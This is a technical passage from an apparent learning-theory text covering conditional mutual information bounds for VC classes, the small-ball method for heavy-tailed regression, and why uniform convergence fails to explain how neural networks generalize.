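For a class of VC dimension d, one ERM learner has a CMI of at most d ln n + 2. This learner fixes an order on the class in advance and outputs the first predictor in that order among those with the fewest training errors. (Infinite classes need an order in which every nonempty set has a first element, and the axiom of choice supplies one.)

Let h be the output on S. If we relabel all 2n points in Z according to h and run the same learner on them, its output h′ agrees with h on all 2n points and comes no later than h in the order. Since h′ agrees with h on S, it makes the same number of errors there, so h comes no later than h′, and the two are the same predictor. The labeling that h gives to the 2n points therefore determines h, so for a fixed Z the learner has at most as many outputs as the class has labelings of 2n points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at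 most e²n^d such labelings, so the entropy of the output is at most log(e²n^d).

With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 94 nats. The general bound on the expected gap is then 13.7%, close to the 13.2% from symmetrization, which counts the same labelings. If the labels follow a rule in the class, the expected risk is at most 1.4%.

Not every ERM learner has low CMI. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that an ERM learner for thresholds could encode the entire training sample in the low-order digits of its threshold. Its CMI would then be close to n bits, although its threshold would predict as well as any other consistent one.

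They therefore also define the evaluated CMI, which replaces W by the losses of W on the 2n examples. The proofs above use W only through these losses, so the risk bounds carry over. Hidden digits in W do not affect the losses, so they do not add to the evaluated CMI. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) shows that every learner whose outputs come from a class of VC dimension d has an evaluated CMI of at most d ln(6n).

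### The conjecture and its failure for proper learners

The factor ln n looks like the logarithm that chaining removes from uniform convergence, and the threshold learner avoids it. Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that a CMI of order d is possible for every class, perhaps with a learner that only approximately minimizes the empirical risk. In the realizable setting, this would give an expected risk of order d/n.

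For proper learners the conjecture is false. A counterexample is the earlier class of functions that label exactly one of N + 1 points 1, with D uniform over the N points whose true label is 0. After (N ln N)/2 examples, about √N of these points remain unseen, so a consistent proper learner almost always picks a wrong function, with a risk of 1/N. Since n · E[R] is at most the CMI in bits, the CMI is at least about (ln N)/2 bits. This bound is only 6.9 bits for a million points, but it grows without limit as N increases, while the VC dimension stays at 1.

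Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes*, prove that for some classes of VC dimension d, no function of d alone bounds the CMI of a proper learner, even one that makes a few training errors. If such a bound existed, the expected risk would be of order 1/n, and by Markov's inequality a sample of order 1/ε would suffice at a fixed δ. But for some classes every proper learner needs order d ln(1/ε)/ε examples, which is a contradiction once ε is small enough. Haghifam and colleagues then restated the conjecture for improper learners.

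Some proper learners do have CMI of order d. The support vector machine separates the training data by the halfspace with the largest margin. A few examples on the margin determine its output, so removing any other example leaves the output unchanged. Haghifam and colleagues show that for halfspaces in k dimensions, a class of VC dimension k + 1, the support vector machine's CMI is at most 2(k + 1) ln 2, so its expected risk is at most 2(k + 1)/n.

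### Where the logarithm comes from

The evaluated CMI of any consistent learner can be bounded from its risk alone, which shows what the extra logarithm measures. Given Z, the information in the losses is at most the sum of the entropies of 2n yes-or-no events, one for each example on which W may err. A consistent learner errs only on ghosts, so the average probability of these events is E[R]/2. An event of probability p has entropy at most p ln(e/p), and since entropy is concave,

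n · E[R] · ln 2 ≤ evaluated CMI ≤ n · E[R] · ln(2e/E[R]).

The evaluated CMI therefore grows more slowly than n exactly when the expected risk tends to zero. Haghifam and colleagues prove this equivalence for every consistent learner and every distribution. For a risk of d/n with d = 10 and n = 10,000, the left side is 6.9 nats and the right side is 86 nats. The right side is larger because an error reveals one coin, but the entropy bound also counts the information in the error's position among the 2n points.

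A different experiment makes this charge harmless. In 2022 Haghifam, Moran, Roy and Dziugaite measured information with n + 1 examples, one of them hidden at random, where the unknown is the position of the hidden example. The most a learner can reveal is ln(n + 1). Under the one-inclusion rule, at most d positions lead to an error, and an error reveals the position completely. The information in the losses is then at most (d/(n + 1)) · (ln(n + 1) + 1). Each error accounts for at least ln(n + 1) nats, so dividing by ln(n + 1) bounds the expected risk:

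E[R] ≤ (d/(n + 1)) · (1 + 1/ln(n + 1)).

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.111%, compared with 0.100% from the leave-one-out argument itself. Hanneke and Wang (2026) remark in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* that the method covers only consistent learners and has found few other applications.

### A majority of five

In October 2026 Hanneke and Wang proved that, in the realizable setting, every class has a learner with an evaluated CMI of order d, even for the worst choice of Z. Their learner shuffles the n training examples, divides them into five blocks, trains a base learner on each and takes the majority vote. If the base learner has an expected risk of at most R(m) on m examples, the evaluated CMI of the vote is at most 1,920 · n · R(n/5) bits, and its expected training error is at most 5R(n/5). With a base learner whose risk is of order d/n, such as the one-inclusion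 rule or a majority of three ERM classifiers, the bound on the evaluated CMI is of order d.

The proof starts from the same sum of 2n entropies and makes the errors rarer.

1. **Independence.** Fix Z and the learner's own random choices. Each base classifier depends only on the coins of the pairs in its own block, so the five classifiers are independent.
2. **Few likely errors.** Because Z is a worst case, its examples are not independent draws. The shuffle, together with some deliberately repeated examples, turns each block into independent draws from the n training examples. The base learner's guarantee applies to that distribution too, so it makes at most nR(n/5) errors on them on average. Outside its own block, a classifier cannot tell training examples from ghosts, so counting both at most doubles this number.
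3. **Sorting the points.** Let p(x) be the probability, over the coins, that a given classifier errs at a point x outside its block. The values of p(x) add up to at most 2nR(n/5) on average, so at most 2ʲ · 2nR(n/5) points have p(x) between 2⁻ʲ and 2^(1−j).
4. **Squaring.** At any point, the classifier whose block contains the point may be useless, since it could err there on every toss. A wrong vote of five still needs two errors among the other four classifiers, which are independent, so its probability is of order p(x)². An event of that probability has entropy of order j · 4⁻ʲ.

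Multiplying the number of points by the entropy gives a total of order nR(n/5) · Σ j2⁻ʲ, where the sum converges to 2. With a single classifier, each point would contribute j · 2⁻ʲ, and the sum over levels would be logarithmic. A vote of three would fail if the useless classifier and just one other erred, so its error probability would also depend on p(x) rather than p(x)². When Z consists of independent draws from D, the base learner's guarantee covers all 2n points, so three classifiers suffice and the shuffle is unnecessary.

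This is the same cancellation as in the analysis of majority-of-three, and the constants are again large. With the one-inclusion rule as base learner, the bound is 9,600d bits, which is smaller than d log₂ n only once n has about 2,900 digits. The resulting bound on the expected risk is about 20,000d/n, while the base learner's own bound is d/(n + 1). The theorem shows that the information in the losses can express the optimal rate, but it does not give a new way to reach that rate, because the proof assumes that the base learner already achieves it.

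| Learner, realizable setting | Quantity | Bound in nats |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with a fixed order | CMI | d ln n + 2 |
| Any learner with outputs in the class | evaluated CMI | d ln(6n) |
| Support vector machine, halfspaces | CMI | 2d ln 2 |
| Every proper learner, for some classes | CMI | none in terms of d alone |
| Consistent learner with expected risk d/n | evaluated CMI | d ln(2en/d) |
| Majority of five one-inclusion rules | evaluated CMI | about 6,700d |
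| Best improper learner | CMI | order d is an open question |

The last row is the part of the conjecture that remains open. A vote of five classifiers is a function on the whole domain, and its values away from the 2n points could reveal the coins even when its errors on those points do not. Nobody has shown how to prevent this for every class. With many labels, the result of Hanneke and Wang holds with the DS dimension in place of d, because the proof uses only which predictions are wrong. In the agnostic setting, Haghifam and colleagues report that a chained version of CMI gives the right order, √(d/n), for the expected gap.

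### Accurate learners that reveal their sample

In stochastic convex optimization, regularized ERM and SGD reach an excess risk of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions k. This is hard to explain with information bounds, as the sample average illustrates. Let each example be a vector of length 1 with independent random signs in its k coordinates, and let the loss be ½‖w − z‖². The inner product of the sample average with a training example is 1/n plus noise, because the example makes up 1/n of the average. With a ghost example, the inner product is only noise. In both cases the noise has a standard deviation of about 1/√(nk).

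For k = 64n, the extra 1/n is eight standard deviations, so almost every coin's outcome can be identified. Each coordinate contains almost no information about any example, but the total across coordinates is large. The CMI is therefore close to n bits and the bound is vacuous, even though the expected gap is exactly 1/n, or 0.01% for 10,000 examples.

Choosing a different learner does not avoid this problem. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2024) proves this for ordinary mutual information, using techniques from attacks on private algorithms. If a learner reaches excess risk ε with n examples on all such problems, then I(S;W) is at least of order k/(ε⁵n⁶) on some distribution, up to logarithmic factors. The same lower bound holds for the sum of the information W carries about each example separately, so the per-example bounds fail too. For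 a learner with excess risk 1/√n, Xu and Raginsky's bound is then at least of order √k/n^(9/4). With 10,000 examples, it exceeds the true excess risk once k is above about 10¹⁴.

The information bound is looser for learners that nearly minimize the empirical risk. On Livni's distributions in k dimensions, if the empirical risk is within order 1/n of its minimum, the excess risk is also of order 1/n up to logarithms, but the information bound is at least of order √k/n. With 100 million dimensions and 10,000 examples, the bound is at least of order 1, while the excess risk is near 0.0001. Because the loss is again a squared distance, the Rademacher argument, which uses concentration and symmetrization, gives a dimension-free bound on every predictor at once.

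CMI is capped at n bits, which is an advantage, but an accurate learner's CMI can be of the same order as the cap. Yueksel's *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) reports that Attias and others proved a lower bound in 2024. In high dimension, every learner that reaches excess risk ε with high probability has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some convex problem (if the learner is proper), and at least order 1/ε for strongly convex losses. The optimal sample sizes are of the same order, so a learner that uses no more data than it needs reveals a constant fraction of the n coins. In 2025 Voitovych and others showed that this leak is practical to exploit. A test with access to the learned vector and the mean of the distribution can flag a constant fraction of the training examples while rarely flagging fresh ones.

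Using far more data restores the guarantee. Regularized ERM reaches an excess risk of 0.01 on average with 40,000 examples. If it trains on a random 40,000 out of n, its CMI is at most 40,000 nats, and the bound on the generalization gap falls to 0.01 when n is 800 million. In general this approach needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples, and the lower bound on CMI means that no other accurate learner can improve on that order using the same inequality.

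Evaluated CMI does not help either. Haghifam and others showed in 2023 that it can stay of order n for gradient descent on one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, in 2n² dimensions. For example, with the loss −w·z, gradient descent starts at zero and moves along the sum of the training vectors until w has length 1. With probability above one third, all 2n examples differ. Every training example then has loss −1/√n and every ghost has loss 0, so the losses determine all the coins. The bound stays above 0.7 at every sample size, but the true gap is about 1/√n.

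### Replacing the range of the loss

In both examples the loss differences Xᵢ are tiny, of order 1/n for the average and 1/√n for gradient descent. The bound treats them as if they could be as large as 1. Let m be the average of ρᵢ given Xᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds E[ρᵢXᵢ] by the square root of E[Xᵢ²] · E[m²], and Xᵢ carries at least E[m²]/2 nats about the coin. Therefore

E[ρᵢXᵢ] ≤ √( 2 · E[Xᵢ²] · I(Xᵢ;Uᵢ) ).

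The right side now depends on the root-mean-square size of the difference instead of its range. For the sample average with k = 64n, the right side is at most about 1.2/n, close to the true gap of 1/n.

Wang and Mao published a repair of this kind in 2023, with bounds that multiply the information by a measure of the learner's stability instead of the range of the loss. Their bounds give the right order on the gradient-descent problem, but partly because the learner is stable. E[ρᵢXᵢ] can never exceed the root-mean-square size of Xᵢ, so the information improves the inequality above only when a pair reveals less than half a nat (0.72 bits). When the coins are fully visible, the bound comes entirely from the size of the differences.

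In 2025, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi instead measured the information in a compressed copy of the output. For the loss −w·z, let θ be a random vector whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (θ·w)(θ·z) equals w·z on average, so replacing w and z by the numbers θ·w and θ·z does not change the expected gap. Adding independent noise of size 1/√n to θ·w does not change the average either. When the learner outputs the sample average, the noisy number reveals only a constant amount about the coins, in any dimension. With projections and rounding of this sort, they obtain bounds of order 1/√n on the problems of Livni and of Attias and others. They conclude that memorization is not necessary for good generalization, since every learner has a companion with a similar gap that does not memorize, but the original learner's output still reveals its sample.

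Yueksel asked in October 2026 whether accuracy also forces information into the loss differences alone, which reveal less than the full list of losses. The paper studies linear predictors of length at most 1 with smooth convex losses such as the logistic loss, plus a regularizer, in dimension at least of order n. Suppose a proper learner has an expected excess risk of at most ε on a whole family of distributions and uses a sample of the optimal size. If an observer sees the loss differences with added normal noise of standard deviation τ, the information about the coins on the worst distribution is of order

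n/(1 + (τ/ε)²) bits.

Without noise, this is a constant fraction of all the coins, and this remains true when the noise is as large as the excess risk. The upper and lower constants are far apart, about 6.9 and 0.0004 in the simplest case, so the theorem determines only the order.

Rearranged, the inequality for E[ρᵢXᵢ] shows that a pair reveals at least E[ρᵢXᵢ]²/(2E[Xᵢ²]) nats, which explains the lower bound. Accuracy in high dimension forces the average of E[ρᵢXᵢ], which is the gap, to be at least of order ε over a suitable mix of distributions. It also keeps the mean square of the differences at order ε², so the ratio is a constant. Accuracy on a single distribution would not force the pairs to reveal anything, because a learner that always outputs that distribution's best predictor reveals nothing about the coins.

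So for every such learner, the loss-difference bound that uses the range stays above a constant on some distribution, even though the gap of every proper learner is at most of order 1/√n by symmetrization. The version that uses the mean square has the right order, but so does the root-mean-square difference without the information term. The result also implies that a learner of this kind can be (ε′, δ′)-differentially private only if ε′ is at least of constant order or δ′ is at least of order ε.

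## Learning from heavy-tailed data by the small-ball method

Most of the bounds so far assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1. In regression, one large error can make the squared loss very large, and many quantities have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. The average loss of even a single fixed predictor can then be a poor estimate of its risk. Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, proved that ERM can still succeed on such data.

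### What the classical proof assumes

Let H be a convex class of real-valued predictors, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The loss is (h(x) − y)², h* is the predictor in H with the lowest risk, and ξ = h*(x) − y is the noise. We measure the size of a function f by ‖f‖ = √E[f(x)²], and we want to bound ‖ĥ − h*‖, where ĥ is the output of ERM. When H consists of all linear combinations of some features, ‖ĥ − h*‖² equals the excess risk.

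The classical proof requires all predictions and labels to lie in a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, which rules out normally distributed noise. It then proves uniform convergence for the excess loss, which limits deviations in both directions. The proof also bounds the squared loss using its steepest slope on the allowed range. This ignores the actual size of the noise, so the bound stays the same even when the labels are almost free of noise.

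### Why a lower bound is enough

For a predictor h, let f = h − h*. Expanding the squares shows that its average excess loss on the sample is

(1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)² + (2/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ f(xᵢ).

The excess loss of h* is zero, so ERM never outputs a predictor for which this sum is positive. Therefore ĥ is close to h* if the sum is positive for every predictor far from h*. Proving this requires a lower bound on the quadratic first term and a limit on how negative the second term, the noise term, can be. Because H is convex, a small step from h* towards h stays in H and cannot lower the risk, so the mean of the noise term is never negative.

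The small-ball method needs no upper bound on the quadratic term, and for heavy-tailed data the upper bound is the hard part. In an example of Mendelson's, a variable Z has absolute value 2√n with probability 1/n² and 1 otherwise. For n = 1,000, the mean of Z² is 1.004. About one in a thousand samples of size n contains a large value, which raises the sample average of Z² to about 5. The average is at least 1 on every sample.

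### The small-ball condition

The class satisfies the small-ball condition with constants κ > 0 and q > 0 if every difference f of two of its members satisfies

Pr[ |f(x)| ≥ κ‖f‖ ] ≥ q.

The condition prevents f from being close to zero almost everywhere. It puts no limit on how large f can be.

For example, let f(x) have Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its fourth moment is infinite, so f² has infinite variance and even Chebyshev's inequality gives no bound on the average of f². Yet |f(x)| is at least ‖f‖/2 with probability 0.45, compared with 0.62 for a normal variable, so the condition holds with κ = 1/2 and q = 0.45. Among 1,000 examples, we expect 450 to pass this threshold. By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than 225 pass with probability at most e^(−101). When at least 225 pass, the average of f² is at least 0.225 · 1/4, or 5.6%, of its mean. By contrast, about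 one sample in 200 contains a single value large enough to push the average above twice its mean.

A mild moment condition is sufficient. Suppose ‖f‖ ≤ L · E|f|. Splitting E|f| at the level E|f|/2 and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the upper part gives

E|f| ≤ E|f|/2 + ‖f‖ · √Pr[ |f| ≥ E|f|/2 ].

The probability is therefore at least 1/(4L²), so the small-ball condition holds with κ = 1/(2L) and q = 1/(4L²). This bound is a form of the Paley–Zygmund inequality. *Low-Rank Matrix Recovery via Heavy-Tailed Quadratic Sampling* (2026) uses the same inequality to get the small-ball constant for a signal-recovery problem.

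### Counting points over the whole class

The proof has to bound the count for every f at once. We fix r, and for each difference f = h − h* with ‖f‖ = r we write g = f/r, so ‖g‖ = 1.

1. **Replace the count by a ramp.** Let φ(t) be 0 up to t = κ/2 and 1 from t = κ on, with a straight line in between. The fraction of sample points with |g(xᵢ)| ≥ κ/2 is at least the average of φ(|g(xᵢ)|). The mean of φ(|g|) is at least Pr[|g| ≥ κ], which is at least q.
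2. **Apply McDiarmid's inequality.** Let G be the most by which any of these averages falls below its mean. Since φ lies between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes G by at most 1/n, however heavy the tails of g. Hence G ≤ E[G] + q/2 except with probability e^(−nq²/2).
3. **Bound the mean.** The slope of φ is at most 2/κ, so symmetrization and the contraction lemma bound E[G] by 8/κ times the expected Rademacher complexity of the functions g. If that complexity is at most κq/32, then E[G] ≤ q/4.
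4. **Count.** At least a fraction q − q/2 − q/4 = q/4 of the points satisfy |g(xᵢ)| ≥ κ/2. Each contributes at least κ²‖f‖²/4 to the sum of squares, so the average of f² is at least (κ²q/16)‖f‖².
5. **Extend to larger differences.** If ‖f‖ > r, convexity ensures that the scaled-down function (r/‖f‖)f is also a difference of the form h − h*. Scaling does not change which points pass the threshold, so the bound holds for f too.

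The proof uses concentration in step 2, where it applies McDiarmid's inequality to a smoothed indicator of the event that |f| is large. It never applies the inequality to f² itself, which need not concentrate. Mendelson says the paper's title means that learning is possible when concentration is false, and that the analysis still uses concentration methods.

In *Bounding the smallest singular value of a random matrix without concentration*, Koltchinskii and Mendelson (2013) applied the same counting argument to matrices with independent random rows. The smallest singular value measures how much a matrix can shrink a vector, and the largest measures how much it can stretch one. The paper shows that a good lower bound on the smallest singular value requires almost no assumptions on the rows, while any useful bound on the largest requires some form of concentration.

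### One radius for the class and one for the noise

Mendelson's main theorem expresses the error of ERM through two distances from h*.

The first radius is the smallest r for which the complexity condition in step 3 holds. It depends on the class and the distribution of x, but not on the labels. The quadratic term is positive for any predictor farther than this from h*, so no such predictor can agree with h* on the whole sample. This radius therefore also bounds the error when there is no noise.

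The second radius controls the noise term, which is measured by multiplying each ξᵢf(xᵢ) by a random sign and averaging over the sample. It is the smallest s for which, with probability at least 1 − δ/4, this average is at most a small constant times s² for every f = h − h* of size at most s. The classical proof uses a similar radius without the factor ξᵢ, so its bound does not depend on the noise level.

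With probability at least 1 − δ − 2e^(−nq²/2), the distance ‖ĥ − h*‖ is at most twice the larger radius.

Mendelson compares the two theories on linear predictors whose weights have absolute values summing to at most R. The coordinates of x are independent and bounded, with variance 1, and the noise has size σ. In high dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, the classical bound on ‖ĥ − h*‖² is R²/√n. The new bound is the larger of R²/n, from the first radius, and Rσ/√n, from the second. With a million dimensions, 10,000 examples, R = 10 and σ = 0.1, the classical bound is 1 and the new one is 0.01. Everything here is bounded, so both theories apply and the improvement does not come from heavy tails.

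### A rate for linear regression

*Performance of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2014) gives an explicit rate for least squares with k features when the noise is independent of x and has mean zero and variance σ².

They apply McDiarmid's inequality directly to the indicators, without a ramp. The region where |f(x)| ≥ κ‖f‖ is a union of two halfspaces, so these regions have a VC dimension of order k. If n ≥ 160,000k/q², uniform convergence over the regions implies that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−nq²/8), every f has at least qn/2 points in its region. The quadratic term is then at least (qκ²/2)‖f‖² for every f.

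For the noise term, choose a basis z₁, …, z_k of the features in which each has mean square 1 and the product of any two has mean 0. Every f of size 1 is then w·z for some w of length 1, so the largest value of (1/n)Σξᵢf(xᵢ) is the length of the vector (1/n)Σξᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is now the feature vector of example i. The cross terms average to zero, and the expected squared length is σ²k/n. By Markov's inequality, the squared length is at most σ²k/(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For ERM's output, the quadratic term cannot exceed the size of the noise term, so

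(qκ²/2)‖f‖² ≤ 2‖f‖ · √(σ²k/(nδ)), and therefore ‖ĥ − h*‖² ≤ (16/(q²κ⁴)) · σ²k/(nδ).

Lecué and Mendelson state the result with 256 instead of 16. The order σ²k/n is the best possible, and the bound is zero when there is no noise.

The condition can hold with the same constants in every dimension. For example, dividing a vector of k independent normal variables by a single suitably chosen random factor gives each coordinate the t distribution above. Every linear combination then has that distribution up to scale, so κ = 1/2 and q = 0.45 work for every k. For k = 10, the theorem requires about 7.9 million examples. With 10 million examples, σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, it bounds the excess risk by 0.13, which is about 130,000 times σ²k/n. The 1/δ in the bound accounts for a factor of 100, and the constants account for the rest.

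The factor 1/δ in the risk bound for ERM is unavoidable if we know only the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise is zero except with probability δ/n, when it equals ±√(n/δ), so its variance is 1. About a fraction δ of all samples contain a nonzero noise value, and the average squared noise on those samples is at least 1/δ. Lecué and Mendelson show that with normal inputs, the excess risk is then of order k/(nδ) with probability of order δ.

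### Where the condition fails

Functions that are usually zero violate the small-ball condition or satisfy it only with tiny constants. If two classifiers disagree on a fraction p of examples, their difference is nonzero with probability p, so q can be at most p. If a class contains pairs of classifiers with arbitrarily small positive p, no positive q works for the whole class.

In *On optimality of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation*, Saumard (2016) calculates how loose the small-ball bounds are for standard regression methods. A histogram with D equal cells contains functions that are nonzero on only one cell, so q ≤ 1/D and the bound is at least of order D³/n. Some combinations of sines and cosines have a sharp peak, even though each function is spread over the whole interval, and the bound is at least of order D^(5/2)/n. With bounded noise, the true rate is D/n in both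 cases. For D = 100, the small-ball bounds are too large by factors of at least 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. For sines and cosines, Saumard recovers the correct rate by assuming that the target is slightly smooth and requiring the small-ball condition only in certain directions.

In other cases ERM itself fails. In an example from Lecué and Mendelson, every label is 1 and the features are indicators of disjoint regions. Suppose there are 100 regions with probability 1/10,000 each. A sample of 10,000 examples misses each region with probability 37%, so it almost certainly misses at least one. The weight on a missed region does not affect the empirical risk, so ERM may set it to any value. The excess risk therefore has no upper limit, even though every feature and label lies between 0 and 1.

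The small-ball condition also cannot replace the complexity condition in step 3. An open question from 2015 was whether complexity can be measured by the Gaussian width of the set of directions, which is the expected largest inner product of a standard normal vector with a member of the set. This would remove the dependence on the distribution of x. *Small-Ball Marginals Do Not Control Restricted Eigenvalues by Euclidean Gaussian Width* (Zhao, 2026) gives a counterexample with 4ⁿ nearly parallel directions for n examples. Each example has inner product zero with any given direction with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The small-ball condition holds in every direction with κ = 1/√2 and q = 1/12, and the Gaussian width is below 2. For n = 10, an average of 1,024 of the 1,048,576 directions have inner product zero with all ten examples.

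### Other losses and weaker conditions

*Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (Mendelson, 2014) extends the method to other convex losses. A Taylor expansion around ξ again splits the excess loss into a noise term, ℓ′(ξ)f, and a quadratic term, ℓ″f²/2, where ℓ″ is the second derivative at a point between ξ and ξ + f. The Huber loss is quadratic up to a threshold and linear beyond it, so its derivative ℓ′ is bounded and an outlier in the labels has limited influence. The curvature ℓ″ is zero on the linear part, so the proof counts the points where |f| is large and the loss is still curved. If the threshold is proportional to the larger of ‖ξ‖ and the first radius, ERM achieves the same error rates with heavy-tailed noise as with independent normal noise. Setting this threshold requires an estimate of the noise level.

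Another approach keeps the loss and changes how the learner averages it. *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (2014) replaces the empirical average with Catoni's robust estimate of the mean. Tournament procedures divide the sample into blocks, compare the average losses of two predictors on each block, and decide by majority vote, so outliers in a few blocks do not matter. Lugosi and Mendelson's survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) treats the ideas behind such block comparisons as central to the small-ball method.

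Tournaments need a quadratic term close to its mean on most blocks, but the small-ball condition guarantees only a fixed fraction of the mean. Mendelson's *Extending the small-ball method* (2017) therefore replaces the small-ball condition with a stable lower bound: with high probability, the average of f² stays close to or above its mean even after we delete any small set of points. Bounded functions, including indicators, satisfy this condition. If an indicator f equals 1 with probability 1%, a block of 100,000 examples contains about 1,000 ones, and deleting any 100 points leaves at least about 90% of the sum. The number of points we can delete shrinks in proportion to ‖f‖², so functions that are nonzero less often need larger blocks.

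The examples need not be independent either. *On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data* (2021) extends the method to sequences in which the dependence between examples fades exponentially with the distance between them. It handles the noise term with concentration inequalities for dependent data, including new ones for tails that fall only polynomially.

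## What the bounds say about neural networks

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks have far more weights than training examples and still make few errors on new data. If alternatives to uniform convergence are useful anywhere, they should be useful for these networks.

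### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the true labels and once on random ones. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, a network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy both times, with the same architecture and SGD settings. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, with the random ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, another network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

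Even a small network can do this in principle. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n distinct points in k dimensions. Choose a direction a along which the points have different projections, number them in that order, and choose thresholds with b₁ < a·x₁ < b₂ < a·x₂ and so on. The network is

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a·x − bⱼ, 0).

Only the first term is nonzero at x₁, so w₁ can be set to match the first label. Only the first two terms are nonzero at x₂, so w₂ can match the second label, and so on. For CIFAR-10, about 103,000 weights are enough to match every training label.

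Several classical explanations of generalization fail for networks that can fit random labels. A class that can match random signs perfectly has a vacuous Rademacher bound. The expected generalization gap on random labels is 90 percentage points, and by the swap identity the uniform stability parameter β is at least as large as the expected gap. Since β does not depend on the labels, the stability bound for the same algorithm on the true labels is also at least 90 points. Explicit regularization does not explain the generalization either, since weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

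*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the effective class were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small, so training error on random labels would be high, as test error unavoidably is. Training error is in fact low, so the class is not simple, yet the networks generalize on real data. This is consistent with the fundamental theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability but may still fail to explain why one algorithm generalizes on one distribution.

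### Bounds that grow with the sample

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained weights. Two prominent ones multiply the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms (the most each matrix can stretch a vector) by a measure of how far the weights have moved from their random starting values. They divide the result by the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the others, and by √n. Theorists hoped that SGD on real data would find weights with small norms.

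Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how these quantities change with n. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell like n^(−0.43), while the distance from the starting weights grew at least like n^0.4, the product of spectral norms grew like n, and the bounds grew at least like n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds scaled better with n when SGD used larger batches. A bound based on the number of parameters, by contrast, shrinks as n grows.

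### The flipped-noise construction

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a cleverer choice of class could rescue uniform convergence. In their linear example, each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is a normal vector in D dimensions with variance 32/D in each, so its squared length is about 32. The learner starts at zero and takes one gradient step per example, which gives the weights

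w₁ = 2nu for the signal and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢ · (noise of example i).

Take D = 1,024n and compute the score, which is y times the output and is positive when the prediction is right.

| Example | Signal contributes | Noise contributes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

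A new example's noise is nearly perpendicular to w₂, so the classifier errs only when a normal variable falls four standard deviations below its mean, about once in 30,000 examples. On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise, which adds 32. If we reverse the noise of every training example and keep the labels, we get a sample S′ in which the classifier gets every example wrong.

The normal distribution is symmetric, so S′ is as likely as S. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of samples, but on the rest it must hold for every predictor at once. With δ = 0.05, it holds on both S and S′ for at least 90% of samples S. For these, the classifier trained on S has risk near 0 but empirical risk 1 on S′, so the bound must be close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that the learner outputs, all of which have tiny risk. The Rademacher bound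 for linear predictors is also uninformative. With ‖w‖ = 6√n, inputs of length about 5.7 and a margin of 36, it is about 1.9 at every sample size.

A similar failure appears in a trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. As the training set size n rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these new points, even though they have the same distribution as the original sample. Near each training point, the decision boundary bulges far enough to put both spheres on the same side, but elsewhere it mostly runs between them. They conjecture that SGD in general finds fits that are simple on a large scale and irregular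 close to the training data.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result is limited to two-sided bounds. In the case that causes trouble, the empirical risk is too high, which does not harm a learner. A one-sided bound on R(h) − R̂(h) over the same classifiers is trivially small, because they all have low risk. But to use that fact, we would already need to know that the risk is low, and the standard tools, including symmetrization, bound both directions. They also show that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in these examples.

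### Uniform convergence for a stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor that stays close to the learned one but belongs to a better-behaved class. For any surrogate h̃,

E[R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] = E[R(ĥ) − R(h̃)] + E[R(h̃) − R̂(h̃)] + E[R̂(h̃) − R̂(ĥ)].

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. The surrogate need not fit the training data, and we don't need to be able to compute it.

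Their main example is linear regression with more features than examples. The labels are a linear function of the features plus normal noise of variance σ², and the learner outputs the shortest weight vector that fits every noisy label exactly. Reversing the sign of the label noise shows that uniform convergence fails here too. The learned predictor misses each reversed label by twice the noise, so its empirical risk on the sample with reversed noise is about 4σ², although its true risk can be close to σ².

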